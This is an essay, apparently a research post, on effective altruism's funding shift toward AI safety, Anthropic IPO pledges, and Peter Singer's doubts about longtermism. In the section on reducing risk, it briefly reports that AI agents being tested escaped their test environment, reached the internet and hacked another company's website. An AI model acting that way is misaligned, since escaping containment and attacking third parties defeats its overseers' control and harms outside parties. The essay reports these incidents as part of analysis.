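The 2024 figure for Coefficient Giving is what remains of the $240 million after subtracting everyone else's gifts, and it looks too low. It implies that the share of the foundation's money spent on catastrophic risks rose from a fifth to half within a year. Late reporting could explain part of the jump, since grants missing from the 2024 records would make the increase in 2025 look larger than it was.

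There is firmer evidence that AI safety itself grew. Coefficient Giving reports that its technical AI safety team made $46 million of grants in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. Better AI models had made safety experiments easier to run, so by early 2025 the team thought the field was short of money and people rather than ideas. The team's increase of $111 million is less than a third of the $370 million in the table. The rest must either have gone to AI policy, training, pandemics and other work, or reflect errors in the estimates. The $157 million also leaves out a good deal of AI safety work. Kairos, for example, which recruits and trains people for the field, has announced $50 million from Coefficient Giving over two years.

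Moore's figures have other limits. The spreadsheet behind them isn't public, a few funders didn't report, and he sorted the money by cause with help from Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He counts only money that goes to work an evaluator has recommended or funded. A commenter on Jacco's post raised a deeper problem, that many foundations support the same charities without calling themselves effective altruists. Government spending on bed nets or AI safety research isn't included in any of these totals.

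### Did aid lose money?

Global health received about half of the $2 billion in 2025, or about $1 billion. In 2024, all causes other than catastrophic risks together received about $960 million, including money for animals and the climate. So spending on global health very probably rose, though spending on catastrophic risks grew faster.

However, much of the new money for health had not yet reached anyone. According to Moore, donations to GiveWell, excluding those from Coefficient Giving, roughly doubled to $490 million in 2025. GiveWell (2026) reports that it raised $616 million in the year to January 2026, up 49 per cent from $415 million the year before, but directed only $427 million to programmes, up 8 per cent from $397 million. It estimates that its 2025 grants will save 86,000 lives.

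Open Philanthropy had cut its aid funding a few years earlier. It set aside $300 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2021 and $350 million in 2022, then $100 million a year from 2023 to 2025. Moore's figures show that its total giving stayed at about $650 million a year from 2022 to 2024, so other causes presumably gained, possibly including AI safety. But the foundation's assets had also lost value since 2021, and a grant set aside in one year can be paid out in another, so the cut doesn't prove that money moved from bed nets to AI research.

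The foundation has since reversed the cut. In December 2025 it committed $175 million for 2026. In July 2026 it raised this to $1 billion, nearly as much as it had given to GiveWell's recommendations in the previous decade, and called the increase a one-off surge. But on 30 November, Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, announced another $1.5 billion for 2027 and $2 billion for malaria over 2027 and 2028. These sums are also commitments rather than money already given. By that date Coefficient Giving had funded about $373 million of GiveWell's recommendations in 2026, well short of the $1 billion.

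According to Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026), the main reason for the increase is that the foundation expects far more money for global health in the coming years. That money will use up the cheapest ways of saving lives, so it makes sense to fund them now. AI is a secondary reason. If AI makes the world much richer, people will need less aid later, so a fixed health budget does more good if donors spend it soon.

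As Coefficient Giving has spent faster, it has lowered its standard for health grants. It used to require that a grant save a year of healthy life for about $50, and now accepts $100. At GiveWell's figure of $5,500 per life saved with bed nets, the $600 million for catastrophic risks in 2025 could have saved about 109,000 people. The true number would be lower, because the most cost-effective programmes can't absorb that much extra money at the same cost per life, but it would still be very large. Where the two causes compete for the same budget, a grant for AI safety can therefore mean that fewer lives are saved than could have been, even in a year when aid grows.

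Governments have done far more to shrink aid than effective altruists have. Total aid fell by more than 20 per cent in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving (2026). Official aid had been over $200 billion a year, so governments withdrew at least $40 billion, about twenty times what Moore's whole network moved.

The balance of spending could shift back towards health in 2026. In March Berger wrote that the foundation's giving for AI might not increase dramatically that year, because he preferred to help start organisations that could use much larger sums in 2027 and 2028. If catastrophic risks get $500 million again and the whole $1 billion for GiveWell is paid on time, Coefficient Giving will spend at least twice as much on health as on catastrophic risks. In July, though, Coefficient Giving said it was still rapidly expanding its work on AI.

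### Careers and opinions

Careers have probably shifted further towards AI than donations have. Donation totals don't include these changes, such as when a graduate who would once have worked on malaria studies AI instead. In March 2025, 80,000 Hours, the movement's main source of career advice, announced that it would put its new effort into helping people work on the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. It thought AI companies might build such systems by 2030. It kept its articles on other problems online.

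Training programmes have grown too. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student project that became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, or MATS, which prepares researchers for AI safety. Its first cohort had five fellows. MATS now runs several cohorts a year of around 100 people each, accepts 4 to 7 per cent of applicants, and reports that over 80 per cent of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. These figures are good evidence that the field attracts talent, but they don't show how many of these people, many of whom were software engineers, would otherwise have worked on poverty.

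Work on poverty has also continued. Coefficient Giving's *Going Bigger* (2026) reports that Ambitious Impact, which helps people start charities, launched eight for global health and development in 2025. The same programme of grants for giving and careers had nearly three times as much to spend in 2026 as in earlier years.

Surveys of the community show that opinion has moved in the same direction as careers. In the mid-2010s respondents chose global poverty as their top cause more often than any other. In 2019 Rethink Priorities, which runs the survey, asked respondents to choose one of five broad areas, and about 41 per cent chose the long-term future and catastrophic risks, more than chose poverty. But poverty still came first when the same people chose from a longer list that separated AI from pandemics and other threats. In later surveys AI has matched or passed poverty.

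Survey results depend on who chooses to answer and how the questions divide the causes. The surveys have repeatedly found that the people most involved in the movement favour long-term causes more than newcomers do. Donations fit this pattern. Moore estimates that about 86,000 people gave through the network in 2025, and outside Coefficient Giving most of the money went to health. The people who advise on careers, award grants and run organisations are more interested in AI than the average donor.

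Small donors may also have fewer obvious ways to help with AI. Moore finds that Founders Pledge is the only charity evaluator like GiveWell that covers AI risk. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*, Scott Alexander writes that billionaires already fund most of the obvious projects, and that small donors can help most by giving to political groups and candidates who can't accept some institutional money. Coefficient Giving is offering up to $20 million to people to found new AI safety organisations, which suggests it has more money than good projects to fund.

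### The wealth from Anthropic

Anthropic may soon change all these figures. Its shares began trading on 19 November 2026 at a price that valued it at about $1.5 trillion. Many of its founders and early staff have long-standing ties to effective altruism. Takvim's *Yüzde 10 bağış sözüyle başlayan hareketin üyeleri milyarder oldu* (2026) reports that Amodei was the 43rd person to join Giving What We Can, as a student in 2010. The Financial Times counted more than 60 current and former employees who had pledged at least 10 per cent of their income, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*.

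Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, sets out what the company and its people have promised. At the closing price on 23 November, $87.64 a share, the promises were worth roughly this:

| Source | Value | Who chooses the recipients | When money could move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion | Anthropic | No timetable |
| Staff pledges and the company's match | $70 billion | Employees | Mostly from spring 2027 |
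| The seven founders' pledge of 80 per cent of their shares | $118 billion | Each founder | Partly from spring 2027, the rest by November 2027 |

The founders' pledge is the largest and the least certain, as Anthropic describes it in a filing as a set of "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, with no legal force. The staff money is closer to reaching charities, since about half the staff take part and the company adds up to three shares for each one they pledge. But employees can put shares into donor-advised funds, which give them tax relief at once and have no deadline for passing the money on.

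Anthropic has already transferred shares to the Public Benefit Fund, but it wholly owns the fund, so no outsider has received anything from the transfer. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies non-profit organisations at Cornell, points out in The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* that a company of this kind, unlike a foundation, lets Anthropic keep control of decisions and makes transparency voluntary. A foundation would have to pay out a minimum share of its assets every year.

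Anthropic's payments so far are tiny by comparison. It has promised $50 million to charities in the San Francisco Bay Area, of which the first $500,000 has gone to a food bank, a shelter and two other causes. It has also promised $200 million for work on AI's effects on jobs and $150 million for a fellowship that places people in non-profit organisations. In 2026 it gave $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. This is political spending, not charity, although someone who thinks regulation is the best protection against AI might count it as AI safety spending.

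The value of the promises rises and falls with Anthropic's share price. The fund and the staff programme lost about $12 billion between 19 and 23 November. Coefficient Giving is also exposed, because its main donors, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, were early investors in Anthropic. A spokesperson told the New York Times that in 2025 they had moved their stake into a non-profit. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen 2026) reports that one participant thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance that the leading AI companies would lose most of their value within two years. After FTX collapsed, effective altruists learned not to rely on a single donor, but many of their current donors could lose money at the same time.

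In October the Against Malaria Foundation announced in *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) that some of the returns on Coefficient Giving's AI investments would go to buying bed nets. This would move money from AI to aid, the opposite of the shift that critics of effective altruism usually describe.

Nobody has published a breakdown of where Anthropic's donors want their money to go. Takvim reports that the early employees hoped to use their wealth against existential risks from AI, and that animal welfare is popular among the staff, some of whom have invited charities to the company's offices to help plan their giving. Moore knows of future donors who are considering animal welfare, biosecurity and AI risk. Anthropic has said that its fund might make direct payments to people whose jobs AI affects. Singer hopes the new wealth will help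 reduce extreme poverty, and calls it "a once-in-a-lifetime kind of opportunity" to do so in KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

Even a modest share of this money would greatly increase the funding for either cause. Suppose the staff programme keeps its value of $70 billion and pays out a tenth of it, $7 billion, in a year. If a tenth of that payout went to AI safety, the field would receive $700 million, more than the movement gave to all catastrophic risks in 2025. If half went to global health, that would be $3.5 billion, over three times what the movement gave to global health that year.

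## What are Singer's reservations about longtermism, and do they hold?

In 2013 Singer argued that the worst thing about extinction, by far, would be the loss of future generations. Since then, however, he has repeatedly told effective altruists that they pay too much attention to the distant future, and he would like much of the new AI wealth to go to people in extreme poverty. He doubts that anyone knows how to make AI less dangerous. He also thinks that talk of extinction puts donors off, and worries that people could use it to excuse terrible acts. Finally, he is unsure whether a happy life that never begins is as great a loss as one cut short.

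### What he has said since 2013

In 2015 Vox journalist Dylan Matthews asked Singer which threats to humanity concerned him most. Singer picked asteroids, partly because he could see what to do about them. NASA was already looking for asteroids on a collision course, and people could work out how to deflect one. He found it very hard to see what would reduce the risk of an AI takeover, "at this stage, anyway".

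He was no more confident when he spoke to the Oxford Political Review (2019). He said that an AI smart enough to take over was perhaps 50 to 100 years away, but admitted that he had no real knowledge of the subject and was only reporting what others had said.

That December, Wiblin and colleagues asked him to set aside the practical problems with longtermism and judge the argument. He called it strong. He was sympathetic to the total view, because it is coherent and he had no better alternative, but he wasn't sure of it. He thought someone who is unsure must still give future lives significant weight. If our species could last a billion years, even a small weight makes the expected loss from extinction enormous. "So I accept that argument," he said.

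Singer's objections in 2019 were practical. He respected people who worked on existential risk and wanted them to continue, but he was troubled that their subject was becoming the public face of effective altruism. He thought few people would respond to it and many more would be drawn to global poverty. In the animal movement, he had seen people join because they loved cats and dogs and later come to care about farm animals. Someone who joined effective altruism to help the poor might similarly stay and hear the arguments about the long term, so even longtermists would gain from a broad movement.

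He also doubted that work on AI safety would achieve much so early. Some machine learning researchers had told him that artificial general intelligence was far off. They thought that if it was 50 years away, we would know much more in 20 or 30 years about how to make it safe. Wiblin replied that forecasts ranged from ten years to a hundred, so some people should work on the problem now as insurance. Singer agreed that this was "perfectly reasonable" as a fairly modest investment.

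Singer (2021) was more critical in *The Hinge of History*, a column for Project Syndicate. He was responding to a blog post in which Karnofsky argued that we could be living in the brief period when life spreads from Earth to the rest of the galaxy. This period began when our ancestors first used tools, about three million years ago, and the civilisation that follows might last for tens of billions of years. Nobody has found any sign of aliens, which suggests that intelligent life is extremely rare and that nobody else will settle the galaxy if we don't.

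Singer accepted that this could be true. But he warned, citing Torres, that people who think this way can come to see every problem except extinction as almost trivial, and can justify almost anything that helps us survive. Lenin and Stalin used Marx's vision of communism to justify their crimes, and the Nazis used the goal of a thousand-year Reich to justify theirs. Singer didn't suggest that any longtermist would accept atrocities, but pointed out that Marx had not contemplated any either. He concluded that we should reduce the risk of extinction in ways that also help people alive now or in the near future.

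Singer told Tyler Cowen in May 2023 that there was too much emphasis on existential risk from AI (Conversations with Tyler, *Peter Singer on Utilitarianism, Influence, and Controversial Ideas*). He said he was no expert, but suspected that people in the field found it a more interesting problem than factory farming or extreme poverty. He also feared that people who learn to ignore present suffering may become more callous, and so make the future worse.

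Singer's position on longtermism seemed mixed in 2024. At the end of May he took part in a conference in Montenegro on existential threats. The Center for the Study of Bioethics says in *New commentary by Peter Singer in Project Syndicate* that it organised the conference with Oxford's Uehiro Centre and the Hastings Center. Singer helped to draft the closing statement, which calls on governments to invest "significant resources" in reducing the risk of extinction, including the risk from superintelligent AI.

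In his column about the conference, published in the Bangkok Post as *Will humans survive the next 100 years?*, Singer reported Toby Ord's estimate that there is a one in six chance we will not. Ord's figure covers all existential catastrophes, not only extinction. Ord also estimated that the world spends less than 0.001 per cent of its output on lowering this risk, and suggested spending 1 per cent. Singer wrote that it would be hard to argue that 1 per cent was too much. That would be roughly $1 trillion a year, about five times what governments then gave in official aid.

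In a question session on the Effective Altruism Forum on 30 July, someone asked Singer what effective altruism was getting most wrong. "Placing too much emphasis on longtermism," he answered. He added that he was not against longtermism at all, and that he thought the movement had already begun to correct the mistake.

Marchese (2024) asked Singer about longtermism again in *Peter Singer*, a November interview for the New York Times. Singer said he would put the future first if he could be certain that this would prevent more suffering than anything he could do today, but that "we don't have that certainty". He also said he thought it was "still an open question" whether it is as bad for beings never to exist, and so never to have happy lives, as it is for someone alive to lose the chance of a happy life.

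By the autumn of 2026, Singer was defending effective altruism against the Trump administration. The US Department of Defense had posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism". In *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz* ("Trump's mistaken war on effective altruism"), Singer writes that he at first took it for satire. In November he visited Bangladesh, whose refugees had prompted his 1972 essay, and explained effective altruism to Kabir in *'Effective altruism' is about finding the most effective ways to help others*, using extreme poverty and the example of a child drowning in a pond.

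In December, Singer called it "a complete mischaracterization" to say that effective altruism is all about AI safety (Associated Press, *Peter Singer, a champion of effective altruism, brings his giving movement to new donors*). He said AI safety is one element, but "not the majority element". He thought the money promised by people at Anthropic and other AI companies could dramatically reduce the number of people in extreme poverty, now about 800 million.

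### Does anyone know how to reduce the risk?

The researchers Singer cited in 2019 expected to have decades to learn how to make AI safe, which now looks too optimistic. In his October 2026 column, Singer describes how AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked another company's website. *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, an Economist editorial republished by the Hindustan Times, says that many recent incidents resemble frightening scenarios that effective altruists blogged about years ago, and calls the movement's record in predicting AI's progress impressive. Someone who had followed Wiblin's advice and started early would be better placed today than someone who had planned to begin in the 2040s.

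These incidents show that AI systems sometimes do dangerous things their developers didn't intend. But hacking a website is very different from killing everyone, and we can't infer from them how likely extinction is or what would prevent it.

The evidence about what works is mixed. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped plans to release its latest model after the model appeared too dangerous in testing. Tests can therefore change what a company does, as donors who fund better tests hope. But the Hindustan Times editorial notes that effective altruists helped to start OpenAI and Anthropic because they wanted people who understood the dangers to be in control. By creating more companies and more competition, they have probably made AI advance faster. If that has also made AI more dangerous, some of the movement's most ambitious attempts to protect humanity have increased the risk to it.

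Singer asked for too much, though, when he told Marchese that we lack certainty. GiveWell isn't certain what a bed net achieves either. What matters is how often safety work helps, how often it does harm, and by how much. Suppose that spending $1 billion either lowers the risk of extinction by one in 10,000 or raises it by the same amount. The cost of saving a life, counting only the 8.2 billion people alive today, depends on how likely the good result is:

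| Chance that the spending helps | Expected fall in risk | Cost per expected life saved |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 10,000 | $1,200 |
| 60% | 1 in 50,000 | $6,100 |
| 51% | 1 in 500,000 | $61,000 |
| 50% | None | No lives saved |

Bed nets save a life for about $5,500. If only people alive now count, someone who thinks AI safety work is only slightly more likely than not to help should therefore prefer nets. If 100 trillion future people count, even 51 per cent confidence that the work helps means 200 million lives saved in expectation, so Singer's doubt would make little difference unless it removed all confidence that the work does more good than harm.

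Singer's preference for asteroids also has a drawback, which is that the risk they pose is so small. Beckstead, Singer and Wage put the chance of extinction by asteroid this century at about one in a million. Removing that risk completely would do only as much good as lowering the risk from AI by one in a million. If the risk from AI is 5 per cent, that is one 50,000th of it. A donor might reasonably choose to work on AI, even though it is much harder to understand, because the risk is so much larger.

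### Does talk of extinction put people off?

Singer's worry about the movement's public face rests on a claim about what ordinary people care about, and psychologists have tested a similar claim. *How Important Is the End of Humanity?*, by Coleman and colleagues, reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. Most participants thought that preventing extinction was a global priority and that society should spend far more on it. But they saw it as one important problem among several, and arguments did little to change their minds. The median American participant put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent, and participants thought it would have to be about 30 per cent before prevention became the top priority.

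So concern about extinction is more widespread than Singer supposed. People who would never call themselves longtermists want governments to do something about it, a position close to that of the Montenegro statement. Far fewer people agree that extinction matters more than anything else, and an effective altruist who leads with that claim will probably lose listeners.

The studies measured opinions, though, and Singer was talking about who would join a movement and give. Donations support him better. Outside Coefficient Giving, the movement's donors gave most of their money to health in 2025 and only about a tenth to catastrophic risks. This may be partly because small donors have few obvious ways to help with AI.

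His comparison with cats and dogs also has some support. In the movement's own surveys, the people most involved favour long-term causes more than newcomers do. This could be because people join to help fund bed nets and later change their minds, but it may also be because newcomers who care mainly about poverty tend to leave.

Since 2019, the damage to the movement's reputation has become political as well. In his October column, Singer writes that the concern with catastrophic risk is what angered the Trump administration. A movement that only bought bed nets would probably not have attracted the Pentagon's attention. But the administration objects to people who want to slow AI down, and it would still object to them if they talked more about malaria.

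Wiblin had suggested a different solution in 2019. Work on poverty needs many donors, while work on existential risk mainly needs a few experts, officials and very careful funders, so the two causes need different kinds of movement. He wondered whether people who focus on the long term should call themselves longtermists and leave the name "effective altruism" to the others. Singer thought this was possible. Separate names would address his complaint about the movement's public face without moving any money from AI safety to aid, so that complaint implies little about where the money should go.

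### Could longtermism excuse almost anything?

Several readers of *The Hinge of History* on the Effective Altruism Forum thought that Singer's warning applied too broadly. One imagined a critic telling the young Singer that someone could justify violence against farmers by citing his claim that people inflict terrible suffering on billions of animals. Singer would not have accepted this as a reason to keep quiet about factory farming, and almost any moral view that ranks problems by importance can be abused in the same way. The reader added that no prominent researcher on existential risk had publicly recommended violence.

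Another reader objected to Singer's comparison of longtermism with utopian ideologies that ended in mass murder. One could also compare longtermism with the campaigns that persuaded people to care about foreigners and animals, which turned out well. Singer should find this comparison natural, since he wrote *The Expanding Circle* about such progress and told the Forum in 2024 that we neglect future beings as we neglect distant people and animals.

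The two causes still differ in how easily people can check the results. Anyone can visit a factory farm and see whether the animals are suffering, so a campaign that fails to help them will eventually look like a failure. But nobody can check whether a sacrifice today has made a galaxy of happy people more likely, so leaders who promise such a future can keep demanding sacrifices for it indefinitely, as Stalin's government did. This makes the abuse Singer describes harder to stop.

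A firm rule against atrocities would offer some protection, and one reader pointed out that people can combine such rules with a ranking of problems. But Singer himself can't rely on such a rule. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he would torture a terrorist's five-year-old daughter if it were the only way to stop a nuclear bomb from killing millions. In the Forum session he repeated the example and said that in practice he gives no weight to moral theories that forbid torture absolutely. If huge stakes can excuse almost anything, the problem comes as much from the utilitarianism he shares with many longtermists as from their concern for the future.

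He has no principled way to limit the role of huge stakes, either. Cowen described a gamble he had once put to Bankman-Fried, with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second, equally happy Earth and a 49 per cent chance of destroying the one we have. Each round increases the expected number of people by 2 per cent. If we play ten times, doubling the population whenever we win, the results are:

Chance that anyone survives: 0.51^10 ≈ 1 in 840

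Population if we win every time: 2^10 = 1,024 Earths

Expected population: 1.02^10 ≈ 1.22 Earths

Bankman-Fried had said he would keep playing. Singer thought this had more to do with gambling than with utilitarianism, since in the real world nobody can keep doubling the good. But he called the paradox "somewhat baffling" and didn't claim to solve it. When a participant in Toby's session asked at what point one should stop accepting the strange conclusions that expected value leads to, Singer said he had no good answer and that his own approach was "more pragmatic than principled".

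Neglect is a more realistic danger than atrocity. A funder who thinks that only extinction matters could let children die of malaria just by no longer paying for bed nets. That is close to Singer's fear that people will become callous, for which he gave no evidence. The movement's giving so far suggests otherwise, since donations for global health rose in 2025, although spending on catastrophic risks grew much faster. But those are totals for the whole movement, and some people in it may well care less about the poor than they once did.

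### Should the work also help people alive now?

Singer ended his 2021 column by arguing that helping people to escape poverty and get an education is worth doing whether or not we are living at a turning point in history. If we are, he wrote, it is as likely to improve the outcome as almost anything else we could do.

The first reader to reply thought it extremely unlikely that poverty relief would reduce existential risk as much as work aimed at it, such as AI safety research. Singer doesn't explain how it would. Education might produce more scientists and wiser governments, and a less desperate world might be more peaceful. But economic growth could also bring more AI companies and more laboratories able to make a dangerous virus. Another reader defended Singer by citing a model in which inequality contributes to the collapse of societies. The model covers population, wealth and natural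 resources, so we can learn little about AI from it.

Greaves and MacAskill estimate that well-chosen AI safety spending has a small but real chance of averting a catastrophe. It would be surprising if bed nets happened to reduce the risk as much. Even if poverty relief were a hundredth as effective at reducing it, a donor who counted 100 trillion future people would still save far more lives in expectation by funding AI safety.

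Beckstead's view that saving lives in rich countries may do more for the long-term future than saving lives in poor ones is a more awkward problem for Singer. If Beckstead is right, someone who chose present projects by their effect on the future might fund hospitals in Boston. Singer can avoid this by saying that we should help the poor for their own sake and treat any benefit to the future as a bonus. That is a good reason to help the poor, but it doesn't make poverty relief a way to reduce extinction risk.

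His proposal works better as a test for choosing among ways to protect humanity. Preparing for pandemics passes easily, because it saves lives even if no pandemic threatens our survival. Preventing nuclear war passes too. AI safety may also pass, since an AI catastrophe could kill everyone now alive, and making today's systems less likely to hack other companies is useful in itself. A donor who took Singer's advice literally could fund AI safety research, but she would have no reason to fund projects that matter only if people settle the galaxy.

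Marchese asked him about a similar choice: if a fire in your yard threatens people's lives, shouldn't you put it out instead of working on a fire retardant that could one day save millions? Singer said you should put out the fire, because you can be highly confident of doing a lot of good, and return to the fire retardant tomorrow. But he didn't trust the intuition behind the question, because our ancestors evolved to deal with immediate problems and could do nothing about the distant future. His answer works for someone who can do both jobs, but it doesn't help a donor with $5,000, who can't spend the same money again tomorrow, when just as many children will be at risk from malaria.

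### Is AI safety really a minority interest?

Singer is right that AI safety is "not the majority element" if we go by money. Catastrophic risks of every kind received about 30 per cent of the movement's giving in 2025. In The Standard's *Effective Altruism*, an explainer from the news agency AFP, the philosopher Richard Chappell, a former student of Singer's, lists the movement's three big causes as global poverty, factory-farmed animals and global catastrophic risk.

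Money is only one measure, though. 80,000 Hours puts its new effort into AI. According to the Hindustan Times editorial, many adherents see stopping AI from wiping out humanity as the urgent duty. Someone who meets effective altruists through a career adviser or an AI company could easily conclude that preventing this is the movement's purpose.

The figure could change soon, because the Anthropic money is much larger than everything the movement gives now. Singer's remark to the Associated Press describes the movement as it has been, and his advice to the new donors is partly meant to keep it that way.

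### Has Singer changed his mind?

What he said in 2024 sounds like a retreat from the 2013 essay. Set beside his interview of 2019, the change looks smaller:

| Question | 2013 | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How bad is the loss of future lives? | Far worse than the deaths of everyone alive | Uncertain, but it deserves significant weight | An open question whether it is as bad as the same loss to people alive now |
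| Can we reduce the risk? | Probably, though good projects are hard to identify | Yes for asteroids and nuclear war, doubtful for AI | We lack certainty |
| Does it come before present needs? | The essay doesn't say | It can take a significant share of resources | It could be reasonable to focus on the present |
| Should anyone spend more on it? | Yes, on research to begin with | Yes, on the more concrete risks | Yes, governments should spend far more |

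Singer has become less definite about the first question. Beckstead, Singer and Wage wrote that future generations matter just as much as ours, which would be hard to write if you thought it an open question whether non-existence is as bad as losing a happy life. But their essay argued only that existence can be a benefit, not that failing to create a happy person is exactly as bad as taking happiness from someone alive. Singer could doubt the second claim and still keep most of the argument.

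The doubt also matters less than it seems to. For the donor with $5,000, AI safety overtakes nets once she counts about 10 billion future people. If each of them counts for less than a person alive now, she needs more of them:

| Weight of a future life compared with a present one | Future people needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 10 billion |
| 10%, the example de Lazari-Radek and Singer gave in 2014 | 100 billion |
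| 1% | 1 trillion |

If birth rates stay low and only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever live, the weight a donor gives to future lives can decide where she donates. If humanity lasts for around a billion years, even a weight of 1 per cent is more than enough to favour reducing extinction risk. Singer made this point in 2019, when he said that giving future lives some weight makes the expected loss from extinction very great. In 2024 he stated the uncertainty but neither drew nor rejected that conclusion, saying only that it could be reasonable to focus on the present, where we can be more confident in what we are doing.

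Singer was also uncertain long before 2013. He told Wiblin and colleagues that he had tried to defend something like a person-affecting view in the 1970s, that Parfit's criticism of it was "devastating", and that he had been unsure about population ethics ever since. He didn't think his position had changed much in recent years. By this account, the 2013 essay's confident tone was the exception. Beckstead had just finished a dissertation on the subject, and the essay may express his convictions more fully than Singer's.

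Singer now seems to distance himself slightly from the argument. In his October 2026 column, he writes that "some of them", meaning effective altruists who worry about catastrophes, held that the loss of all future generations would far outweigh any short-term concern and that preventing it should be the top priority. He doesn't mention that he put his name to much of this argument in the 2013 essay. But that essay never called preventing extinction the top priority, so he has nothing to retract on that point.

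His practical doubts have been more consistent. In 2013 he and his co-authors admitted that they found it hard to identify good projects, and he has said much the same about AI since 2015. In 2024 he told governments, which spend almost nothing on extinction risk, to spend more, and effective altruists, who spend a great deal, to talk about it less. These messages are compatible, but they fit together less well when it comes to money. If the world really spends a thousandth of what it should, private donors who try to fill part of the gap are doing what effective altruists usually recommend, and Singer hasn't explained why they should leave it to governments.

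Singer has mostly changed his emphasis and how firmly he is willing to speak for people who may never exist. On AI, if anything, he has become more sympathetic to effective altruists' worries. In 2023 he thought that they worried about it more than the facts justified. In December 2026 he told the Associated Press that their concern was understandable after the incidents in which AI had "got out of control", and that things could get much worse. He has not changed what he supports himself. In most years he gives away 30 to 50 per cent of his income, and the causes he named were global poverty, animal suffering and climate change.
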